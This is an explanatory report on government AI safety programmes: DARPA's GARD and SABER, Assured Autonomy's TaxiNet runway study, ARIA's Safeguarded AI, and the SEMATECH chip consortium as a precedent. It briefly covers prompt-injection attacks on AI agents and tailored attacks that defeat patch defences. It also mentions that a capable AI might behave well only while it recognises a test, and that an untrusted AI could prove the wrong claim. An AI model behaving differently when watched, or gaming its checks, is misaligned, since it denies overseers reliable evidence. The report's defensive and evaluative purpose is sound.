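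Liu and colleagues tested their defence, Segment and Complete, against an attacker who knew how it worked, and its score hardly dropped. Four years later, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patch defences on pedestrian detection, using 94 types of patch, and found that an attack tailored to Segment and Complete "easily bypassed" it. Both results can be correct, because Liu and colleagues used the strongest attack they could find and Zheng and colleagues devised another.

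The defence still helped against attacks that weren't designed to get around it. Across 11 detectors, it raised the average score for finding people from 30.7 to 60.9, though the best rival defence reached 76.5. It gave no protection against one kind of natural-looking patch. Against another kind, the detector scored only 4.2 with the original defence but 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained the defence on their larger dataset. The original had apparently learned the look of its own training patches better than the features that patches share, and DARPA wanted to avoid defences that narrow.

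One rival, PAD, held up well against tailored attacks but took about 30 seconds per image, too slow to be useful in a moving car. DARPA had anticipated this problem, and its call for proposals required teams to report the time, computing power and energy that a defence needed.

These findings support DARPA's decision to separate the testers from the researchers, but they also show the limits of a shared platform built on published attacks. Such a platform can expose ineffective defences, but showing that a defence will withstand an attacker who has studied it also requires someone to design a new attack for that defence.

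### Transfer to the Defense Department

In March 2024 a DARPA official, Matt Turek, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The office promotes AI across the Defense Department and can adapt the tools for military users. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

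GARD was basic research, and DARPA had excluded military systems and datasets from it. After the transfer, the receiving office would still have had to test the defences on real equipment before soldiers could use them. It is unclear whether the office did so.

The public tools have had some use beyond the programme. APRICOT needs little upkeep, and Zheng and colleagues were still comparing their dataset with it in 2025, although theirs has 94,000 images. ART has the best prospects of the software because it predates DARPA's funding. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation on a later DARPA programme, cited ART on a slide about the lack of adequate tools for military red teams. That suggests ART was still well known but not sufficient for their work. Armory depended more on GARD, and it is unclear how actively anyone maintains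 it in 2026. A library of attacks needs regular additions, because new defences soon pass the old tests too easily.

### How far the work applies to language models

GARD's mathematics does not transfer well to language models. Small changes in pixel brightness leave a picture looking the same, so a numerical limit such as ε makes sense. Text has no equally natural measure of the size of a change. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page also does not need to keep the change small.

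The testing methods have proved more useful, particularly the principles that testers should specify what the attacker knows and measure how much a defence harms ordinary performance. Recent work on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead an AI agent, follows both principles without any apparent link to GARD. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports that attacks on an agent running Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time with no defence and 3.7% with the paper's defence. The agent's score on legitimate tasks fell only from 73.6 to 71.0. A competing filter also stopped most of the attacks, but cut that score to 55.1.

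The attacker in this test could read the conversation and adapt to it, which is different from knowing how the defence works. *PromptArmor* (2025) came closer to testing a tailored attack. It used a program that repeatedly modified its attacks according to how well they worked against the defended agent, and the defence kept their success rate low. But both sets of results come from the defences' own inventors, as did the original results for the thirteen defences that failed in 2020. Attacks by a separate team with enough time and money would provide much better evidence.

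### Successors in 2026

DARPA's most direct successor to GARD is SABER, which funds attacks rather than defences. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or under controlled conditions. The programme will assemble a red team to attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An attacker might instead interfere with a sensor, a data link or the surroundings.

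DARPA plans a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises, the first on a ground vehicle and the second on a drone. Companies supply the systems, a red team attacks them, and a government team develops new techniques and measures the results. DARPA will score the red team on how much it degrades a system and on how much time and money the attack takes. It aims to raise this score by 40% over four experiments.

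The combined score doesn't show which factors improved. If all three start at the same value and have equal weight, the red team could reach 40% by cutting its time and cost by 43% each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A faster, cheaper attack is a real threat, but commanders would need to see the three figures separately. The public may not see any of them, because the plan includes classified work.

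SABER was still at an early stage in February 2026, when DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract with the defence company BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) said that more contracts might follow. Bastian wants the programme to cover the older kinds of machine learning in vehicles and drones, which would leave out the language models that industry is working on.

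The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is trying to fill some of that gap. In March 2026 it asked companies for a system that could test any contractor's AI. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reported that the system should run adversarial prompts automatically and favour no vendor. The proposed system resembles Armory, but it would test products for particular missions, including how well people perform when working with them.

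The AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to AI safety research, recommending that DARPA lead a programme with the US centre and NSF on adversarial robustness, how models reach their answers, and how to keep AI systems under control. SABER cannot be that programme, because DARPA had presented it to bidders four months earlier and it covers only part of adversarial robustness. It is unclear whether DARPA has begun the broader programme.

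## Assured Autonomy and Safeguarded AI: paying for evidence that a system is safe

GARD dealt with attacks on AI systems, but these systems can also fail without being attacked. In 2017 DARPA had launched a programme on that problem, Assured Autonomy, which paid for methods of showing that vehicles that rely on machine learning are safe. In 2024 ARIA, the British agency that also backs the Alignment Project, began a more ambitious programme, Safeguarded AI, which aimed to provide much of the evidence of safety as mathematical proof.

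### Why a single approval is not enough

Before aviation regulators approve an aircraft system for service, its developers must completely specify and verify its correct behaviour, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the programme's public website. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because it learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. The network may also keep learning after its approval, in which case the evidence no longer describes it. Even a network that stays the same can become unsafe if its surroundings change, for instance when a vehicle that passed its tests in summer has to drive in snow.

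DARPA therefore asked for "continual assurance", which its *Assured Autonomy* defines as assurance of safety that developers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate while the system operates. Until then, developers had fixed their assurances when they deployed a system, as Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) pointed out.

The research teams combined assurance cases, formal verification and runtime monitors. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Formal verification supplies the strongest evidence, a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets a precise specification. A runtime monitor is software that checks the system as it runs and triggers a safe response when something goes wrong.

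Suppose engineers claim that an aircraft can taxi without leaving the runway. They might support this with three narrower claims:

1. The steering program returns the aircraft to the centreline whenever it receives the correct position. The engineers can prove this.
2. In daylight, a neural network estimates the position to within half a metre. They can only test this.
3. If the estimates become unreliable, a monitor notices and stops the aircraft before it reaches the edge. They can prove the stopping distance and test the monitor.

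The engineers then use the monitor's records to check the argument. If the monitor stops the aircraft on most wet mornings, the claim about the network is too broad, and they have to narrow the claim or retrain the network.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that in this design the network may still behave unexpectedly, but without affecting safety. The design is attractive because a monitor and a braking routine are usually much simpler than a network, and so easier to verify. But the monitor has to recognise trouble in time, and there has to be a safe response available, which is harder in the air, where an aircraft can never safely stop as it usually can on the ground.

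A monitor can also report degrees of confidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes software that calculates how confident a safety crew can be, during a mission, that a required property still holds. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links such measurements to the risk estimates behind an assurance case, so that engineers can revise the estimates as experience accumulates.

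### Steering an aircraft by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for the programme, shows how much work it takes to gather this kind of evidence. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional, hand-written program turns those two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

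In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell its partners at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect weaknesses. Their software varied the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, the researchers relaxed the requirement, giving it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and requiring it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

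They gave each run a score, ρ, for how comfortably the aircraft passed or how badly it failed. If e(s) is its distance from the centreline after s seconds, the standard definition gives:

ρ = max over t ≤ 10 of [ min over s ≥ t of (1.5 − e(s)) ]

The inner part finds the aircraft's worst moment after time t, and the outer part picks the most favourable t in the first 10 seconds. A positive score is a pass. An aircraft that settles within 1 metre of the line scores at least 0.5, while one that drifts 4 metres away and stays there scores −2.5. Search software can use this score to distinguish a near miss from a safe run and look for worse conditions nearby.

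In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. To locate the fault, the researchers repeated failed runs but gave the steering program the aircraft's true position. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the neural network.

Some failures were easy to explain. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings, and the aircraft typically ended up about 30 metres off course.

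The aircraft's own shadow was another cause, and it was harder to identify. TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest, but poorly on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the shadow entered the camera image shortly after noon. They ran a test under a clear sky in which only the time of day changed, then repeated it with the simulator's shadows switched off. Without shadows, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

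The researchers then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size as Boeing's.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the worst stretches of runway | 86% | 0.5% |

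The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse along the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions. In a further experiment, adding 20% more images to an existing training set raised the pass rate from 82% to 85% when the extra images showed varied conditions, but lowered it to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Fixing a known failure can therefore cause new ones, and evidence about one version of a network is a poor guide to the next, which is a good argument for continual assurance.

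Fremont and colleagues acknowledged that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype. The percentages also apply only to one simulated runway in conditions the researchers chose. The results would presumably have been better if every aircraft had started on the centreline, and snow or faded paint might have made them worse. Even after 4,000 runs without a failure, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,300 in those conditions.

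### Tests on real vehicles

The programme's first phase lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle (DARPA, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, 2020).

| Vehicle | Researchers | Testing partner | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft on the ground | Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT | Boeing | Went around an obstacle, and stopped when its camera view was obscured |
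| Off-road military vehicle | HRL Laboratories | US Army | Followed a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania | Northrop Grumman | Inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map |

These tests used the tools outside the simulator, but mostly in settings the researchers understood well. The aircraft could always stop. HRL proved properties of the software that sorts laser-scanner readings into ground and obstacles, and its monitor measured how far the system departed from the mathematical model. If the gap grew large, the proof would no longer apply.

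The undersea vehicle had the least predictable surroundings. DARPA reported that the vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for its mission, but gave no figures for safety. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technologies. CPS-VO's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report* likewise concluded that open environments make the technical problems harder and that assurance depends on context.

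DARPA wanted the programme to produce public tools for commercial and military developers. One is Berkeley's VerifAI, the toolkit used in the TaxiNet study. Vanderbilt built another, ALC, for designing, training and verifying systems with learning components. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists Vanderbilt's 2018 contract at up to $9.9 million over more than six years, nearly as much as NSF spent on all 11 of its first-round safety grants.

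*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an official summary, also lists workshops, publications and a competition for software that verifies neural networks. These results are useful to the research field, but they do not measure how much safer any vehicle became. DARPA's page on the programme gives no final assessment, so it is unclear how far the later phases overcame the limits of the first.

### Safeguarded AI's original plan

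ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million and an end date of December 2027. The first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, wanted to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would let such a system act only after checking a proof that it was safe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. For a grid, it would cover power stations, demand and weather.
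- **Specification:** a precise statement of what counts as safe, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout.
- **Proof certificate:** evidence that the controller meets the specification when it acts in the world model. A verifier, a small and trusted program, checks it.

A certificate can be very hard to find and still easy to check. One type, which Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham is studying for the programme, is called a supermartingale. It gives every state x of the grid a danger score, V(x), that satisfies three conditions:

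- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state, such as a blackout.
- From any state, the average score one step later is no higher than V(x).

If x₀ is the state in which the grid starts, it follows that:

P(the grid ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ V(x₀)

With a starting score of 0.001, the chance of a blackout is at most one in 1,000, however long the controller runs. Developers can train a neural network to find the scores without trusting it, because the verifier checks the conditions independently. The guarantee covers every state in the model, including ones no tester would have tried.

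ARIA funded 22 teams to work on the theory, and six more to study social and legal questions, such as how to turn people's differing views of acceptable risk into one specification. It offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. The largest planned award, £18 million, would go to one non-profit to develop the machine learning.

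### From safer AI to safer software

ARIA never made that award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the competition. The most advanced models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already concluded that he would probably reject every bid. Stopping early saved public money, but it must have frustrated the teams that ARIA had paid to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

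ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in areas such as energy and healthcare, and asked for cybersecurity projects instead. It said this was because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This undermined the original plan, because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can also use the AI system without one.

| Part of the programme | Money announced | Recipients | Position in 2026 |
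|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Not separately stated | 22 teams | Seven projects closed by August, 15 active |
| Software platform and interfaces | £14.2m | Three to six teams expected | Larger scope; the £18m below went to the theory and software tools |
| Machine learning | £18m | One non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams | Continuing to their planned end |
| Cybersecurity | £2.5m to £3.5m per team in the autumn call | Eight projects by October | New focus for applications |

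Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple by April 2026, set out the new aims in May. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now wants AI agents to produce software together with proofs that it works. One precedent is HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The effort needed to prove that software works has historically grown too fast as systems get larger, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce it.

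The eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Under ARIA's newer call, teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified component. DARPA similarly separated testers from researchers in GARD. Outside attacks are just as important when there is a proof, because they can reveal what its assumptions left out.

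The change makes the programme more likely to succeed, but success would achieve less. Developers can specify a firewall far more exactly than a national grid, and the demand for secure software is obvious. However, Dalrymple had set out to make powerful AI safe to deploy, whereas verified software mainly limits the damage that AI systems, or people using them, can do. People who worry most about losing control of AI would probably see the new programme as only a partial answer.

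### Whether a guarantee can cover the real world

Dalrymple argued for the original plan on the grounds that when stakes are high, "promising test results aren't enough", as ARIA quoted him. Testers can try only a small share of the situations a system will meet, and a capable AI system might behave well only while it recognises a test. A proof covers every situation in the model. It also lets a regulator check a safety claim without trusting either the developer or the AI system that wrote the proof.

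The obvious objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. An engineer could have produced a valid proof about TaxiNet in a simulator without shadows, and the aircraft would still have gone astray on clear afternoons. In general:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall limit is then about 1%. A stronger proof would barely lower it, so the developers should put their remaining effort into checking the model.

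Supporters can reply that a model may include the modelers' uncertainty. Modelers can specify a range of probability distributions for the wind, rather than just one, and require the proof to hold for all of them. ARIA's theory teams are developing languages that allow this. However, this helps only with uncertainties that someone has thought of, and if the range is wide enough, it may be impossible to prove that any moving aircraft is safe.

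Runtime monitoring offers some protection against what the modellers missed. Ammann proposes software that compares observations with the model and flags anomalies, and in some applications a backup controller could take over. Such a monitor might have caught TaxiNet's shadow problem. But a power grid in a storm can't safely stop the way a taxiing aircraft can, so its backup controller would need its own safety argument.

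The most convincing reply is to choose systems that people can model almost exactly, as ARIA has now done. A computer program is one example because it follows defined rules, although a proof about it may not cover a fault in the chip or an employee who gives away a password. This reply does not extend to a general-purpose chatbot. Engineers can define a blackout, but they have no comparable definition of harmful advice across millions of conversations.

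Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the right specification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She also accepts that the benefit of using AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A verifier can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy AI system, but if that system also helped to write the specification, it could supply a valid proof of the wrong claim.

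## SEMATECH: how rival chip makers and the US government shared research

Most government programmes on AI safety are too new or too poorly documented for anyone to judge how well they work. SEMATECH (semiconductor manufacturing technology) offers better evidence. Its members were direct competitors, it received federal money for more than eight years, and Congress had its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examine it repeatedly.

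### Earlier consortia and the 1984 law

The idea for SEMATECH came partly from Japan. In the late 1970s, Japanese chip makers and their government ran joint projects on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for fitting huge numbers of transistors on one chip. The economist Kenneth Flamm says in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), the record of a symposium on chip consortia, that people generally credited these projects with bringing Japanese manufacturing up to world standard. Japan largely dropped the model in the 1980s, just as the Americans were copying it, and took it up again in the 1990s under SEMATECH's influence.

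American companies first tried cooperating without the federal government as a partner. In 1982 chip makers set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation to coordinate funding for university research. The same year, computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which ran its own laboratories in Austin, Texas. MCC's research covered computing broadly, including software and computer design, but the chip makers' most urgent problem was manufacturing.

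Antitrust law discouraged this kind of cooperation. A court could treat an agreement between rivals as a conspiracy against their customers, and anyone who proved harm could collect three times the loss. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced both risks for joint research. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that under the current version of the law, courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically, and a qualifying venture that loses pays only the actual damages.

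Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told the National Research Council symposium that before the law changed, chip companies could hardly discuss their work with one another except at certain conferences. Once they could talk, they found they were all working on much the same problems.

### Why the chip makers needed help

American companies designed excellent chips but made them badly. Moore said that 98% of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) reached the end of the production line in Japanese factories, compared with 80% to 90% in American ones. A Japanese plant produced two or three times as many wafers as an American plant with identical equipment in the same time. Intel and most of its American competitors lost money in 1986.

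The Defense Department was worried too, because its weapons depended on advanced chips. A department task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found that Japan led in 12 and the United States in five, with the other eight about even. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) reports that the industry's trade association began planning a consortium in September 1986, and that 14 companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, incorporated SEMATECH as a non-profit in August 1987. Congress authorised federal grants that December.

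### Money, staff and votes

The annual budget was about $200 million, and members had to supply at least half of it. Each company's dues depended on its chip sales in the previous year, or on its chip purchases if it mainly made electronic equipment. The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership* gives the rate as 1% of sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) confirms the range and notes that it could weigh more heavily on small companies. Under these terms, a company with sales of $50 million would pay the $1 million minimum, or 2% of its sales, while one with sales of $5 billion would pay the $15 million maximum, or 0.3%.

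The federal share came through DARPA, which later ran GARD. An independent accountant had to certify the members' contributions before the government released each payment, so companies could not leave taxpayers to cover money they had promised. By the end of 1991, members had paid $393 million, DARPA $370 million and the state of Texas the equivalent of $6 million.

Members also promised to fund the consortium in full for its first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving. A company that joined late had to pay dues for every year it had missed. This rule was meant to stop companies from waiting to see whether SEMATECH succeeded, but it made joining more expensive every year.

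In 1991, 219 of the consortium's 716 staff were on loan from member companies, usually for two years. They made up nearly 60% of the technical staff. They did the research in Austin and then took what they had learned back to their companies, which is often the hardest part of using someone else's results. One senior engineer on loan told GAO that his company had screened seven applicants for each one it sent for interview. SEMATECH would not hire a borrowed employee permanently without the company's consent, to reassure members that they would get their best people back.

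Each member had one vote on the board, whatever it paid. The equipment and materials suppliers shared a single voting seat, and DARPA attended without a vote. A senior SEMATECH executive said DARPA had neither micromanaged the consortium nor pushed it towards military research. But before signing the agreement in May 1988, DARPA used its control over the money to demand a more detailed plan and a commitment to spend at least 20% of the budget on outside research.

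Formal public oversight worked less well. Congress had created an advisory council of five officials and seven presidential appointees from industry and other fields. By November 1989, almost two years later, the council had still not met, because the Defense Department had not sent the president any names. The council's first annual report came out anyway, written by a Commerce Department official who recommended that the government keep paying $100 million a year.

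### From shared production lines to better equipment

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It built a chip factory in Austin, where members would develop manufacturing methods together on two production lines, one using memory technology from IBM and the other using technology from AT&T. Construction of the factory and its utility building, plus office renovations, cost $177 million.

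Moore said the plan got off to a slow start. Some members expected SEMATECH to give them the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. A research factory also turned out to be of little use for improving manufacturing unless it ran at full volume, like a commercial one. The consortium also had no full-time leader at first.

In 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that those suppliers would not survive the loss of business. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reported that four of the world's five largest equipment suppliers were Japanese by then. American chip makers might soon have to buy their most important machines from companies with closer ties to their competitors.

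SEMATECH therefore moved money from manufacturing methods to equipment. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mainly contracts with suppliers, and the Austin factory was running at about 60% of capacity. The change was expensive because SEMATECH could not cancel all its orders for machines it no longer needed. It sold one memory tester for $105,000 little more than two years after paying $500,000 for it. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) concluded that if SEMATECH had studied the suppliers properly at the outset, it would have funded the right projects sooner and might have built a cheaper factory.

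Rivals could also share research on equipment more easily than their production methods, which were part of their competitive advantage. All the members bought machines for steps such as etching and lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), so a more reliable machine helped every member without any of them having to reveal how it designed its chips.

### What SEMATECH delivered

SEMATECH's largest project, on lithography, cost $145 million between 1988 and 1992. Most of the work was with two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group, in a market where Japanese companies had more than 80% of sales. SEMATECH bought 14 of GCA's older machines and put them in four members' factories, where engineers could record how the machines performed in daily production. GCA used the results to design its next model, and at least three members bought or planned to use its new machines.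 But GCA did not succeed commercially, and its parent company closed it in 1993.

Some of SEMATECH's most useful results were much cheaper. It wrote a standard method for testing new equipment, which included long "marathon" runs that showed what a machine could do. It also produced software that calculated the full cost of owning a machine, including running costs and the wafers it spoiled. At least eight members adopted the software, and more than 100 suppliers asked for it.

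In an invented example, machine A costs $1 million and machine B costs $1.5 million. Each will process 100,000 wafers worth $1,000 apiece, but A spoils 2% of them and B spoils 1%. A wastes $2 million worth of wafers and B wastes $1 million, so B is $500,000 cheaper overall despite its higher purchase price.

Common specifications also saved suppliers from satisfying every customer separately. Silicon Valley Group had been trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for one of its machines because chip makers wanted different features. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, and the first ten subsystems became the standard machine. According to GAO, this cut development time by nine months.

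SEMATECH also took a leading part in carrying out the technology roadmaps that the trade association designed. The roadmaps set out what the industry's equipment would have to do and by when. This shared schedule let a supplier develop a machine for the whole industry instead of guessing when each customer would need it.

SEMATECH measured its progress by the width of the smallest lines that members could make on a chip using only American equipment. The target was 0.35 microns, or 0.35 millionths of a metre. In July 1992 GAO expected SEMATECH to meet the target by the end of the year, as first planned. The original mission had been to regain world leadership, but the consortium and several members said that reaching 0.35 microns would only bring American equipment level with Japan's.

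### How much credit it deserves

American companies' share of the world chip market rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991, after years of decline. GAO said it was unclear how much of the change was due to SEMATECH. AT&T, a SEMATECH member, warned that American companies usually maintained their market share in recessions and lost share when the market recovered.

Factory yields should be a more direct measure. VLSI Research, a market research company, published the average percentage of chips that worked when factories tested them on the wafer:

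| Year | United States | Japan | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap from 15 points to nine, but this is doubtful as a full explanation. Half of the gap's ten-point fall from its 1987 peak came by 1988, and SEMATECH did not open its factory until November of that year. Companies were evidently improving their factories anyway, although SEMATECH may have helped them continue.

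Members disagreed on whether the dues were worth paying. Of the 13 that answered GAO in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even, and another two said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were getting less than they had expected. The other three, including Intel, gave examples of benefits but no overall verdict. Intel later claimed, according to The Fulcrum's article, that contributions of $17 million had saved it $300 million. That figure is weak evidence because a company can estimate such savings only by guessing what it would have done without the consortium.

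### Complaints from members and outsiders

Harris and LSI Logic had joined for help with manufacturing methods, but the 1989 change of plan took money away from that work. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 as a result of the change, which most other members thought had made SEMATECH useful. SEMATECH officials defended it as an example of the flexibility a consortium needs. GAO agreed that flexibility was needed but thought better planning would have reduced the need for such a large correction.

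Critics also complained that SEMATECH served big companies. Its members were among the largest American chip makers, and many of its contracts went to large suppliers. SEMATECH replied that every member had one vote and equal access to the technology, and that the dues were designed to keep large members from dominating. This answers only part of the complaint, because the number of staff a company could lend generally depended on what it paid. In September 1989, that number ranged from three to 27. A company with 27 engineers in Austin had more influence on daily research than one with three, and could take more of what it learned back to its own operations.

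GAO interviewed executives at ten American chip makers that had not joined SEMATECH. Most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum for membership. The companies had generally benefited only slightly from SEMATECH, if at all, but half of the executives thought it was improving the American industry's position at least moderately. Four said SEMATECH could help them most by sharing information or giving them access to seminars and technical papers, which would have cost it little. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership.

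At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's money could sell it only to members for a year. This gave companies a reason to pay dues, but it hurt suppliers that needed customers worldwide. SEMATECH changed the rule in 1991. Members could still order and receive new machines first, but suppliers could sell to anyone, including Japanese chip makers, once a machine was ready. The head of VLSI Research warned that companies would have little reason to join if they could get similar benefits for free.

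### The end of federal money

Congress had expected to support SEMATECH for five years, until 1992, but nobody had decided how to tell when the job was done. DARPA proposed paying $80 million in 1993 and then making SEMATECH compete with companies and universities for project money. Ten of the 12 remaining members told GAO they would not or probably would not make up the difference, and congressional committees recommended keeping the grant at $100 million.

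GAO suggested several ways to set an end point for federal funding. The government could stop when American companies caught up with Japan, or reduce its share every year. SEMATECH's officials proposed that the government keep funding the consortium until one of the largest members left because it was no longer benefiting enough. That test would have favored the recipients, since a company has little reason to leave while taxpayers pay half the cost.

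The industry eventually decided not to ask for more government funding, "much to the surprise of the people back here in Washington", as Moore put it. Because losing certain government funding would significantly affect SEMATECH's income and membership, GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995) told the consortium to state in its accounts that it did not intend to seek that funding after 31 December 1996. Moore estimated that the federal government had contributed a total of about $850 million.

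SEMATECH was founded to help American companies compete with foreign ones, but in 1996 it admitted foreign companies, including Philips, Hyundai and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, and became International SEMATECH. The change made sense because the industry was about to move to larger, 300-millimetre wafers, and equipment makers could not afford to develop separate machines for companies that moved at different times. One drawback of this coordination was that some suppliers invested in the new machines before chip makers were ready to buy them.

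Flamm considered the members' willingness to continue without a subsidy the best evidence that SEMATECH was worth its cost to them. But that willingness was far from universal, since some founders had left and almost no new American companies had joined. It also doesn't show that the public subsidy was worthwhile, and the few statistical studies of members' research spending haven't settled that question. Moore argued that Intel now paid more tax each quarter than the government had ever spent on SEMATECH, but Intel would have paid much of that tax anyway.

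### How the US consortium differs

In its original announcement, NIST described the US consortium as a "convening space" for organisations to share information. NIST never promised another SEMATECH, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing what the consortium would need in order to do similar work.

| Feature | SEMATECH in its first five years | US consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 founders with about 80% of US chip-making capacity | 190 listed in October 2026, from AI developers to libraries |
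| Money | About $200m a year, roughly half of it federal | No payments to members and at most a nominal fee |
| Staff | Hundreds of employees, plus engineers on two-year loans | Members' staff, usually alongside other work |
| Shared facility | A chip factory | None that NIST has announced |
| Goal | 0.35-micron chips made with only US equipment | A new measurement science for AI |
| Final decisions | A board with one vote per member | A NIST manager |
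| Members' own need | All bought the same kinds of machine | Differs widely between members |

The goal is probably the easiest feature of SEMATECH to copy. The US consortium could, for instance, aim for any two competent teams to get scores within one percentage point of each other when they give the same model the same test. In the international network's joint tests, the first mathematics scores from Singapore and the United States were much further apart. Reducing such gaps would help every developer, and outsiders could check whether the consortium had succeeded. This target is an inference from SEMATECH's experience, and NIST has not proposed it.

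It would be much harder for an AI safety consortium to match the need that SEMATECH's members had for shared research. A chip maker saves money by fixing a faulty machine, but an AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a product, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. If this is right, developers will willingly share work on reliability, because failures drive customers away, but will need more outside pressure or money to share work on rarer and more serious dangers.

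### Proposals for a SEMATECH for AI

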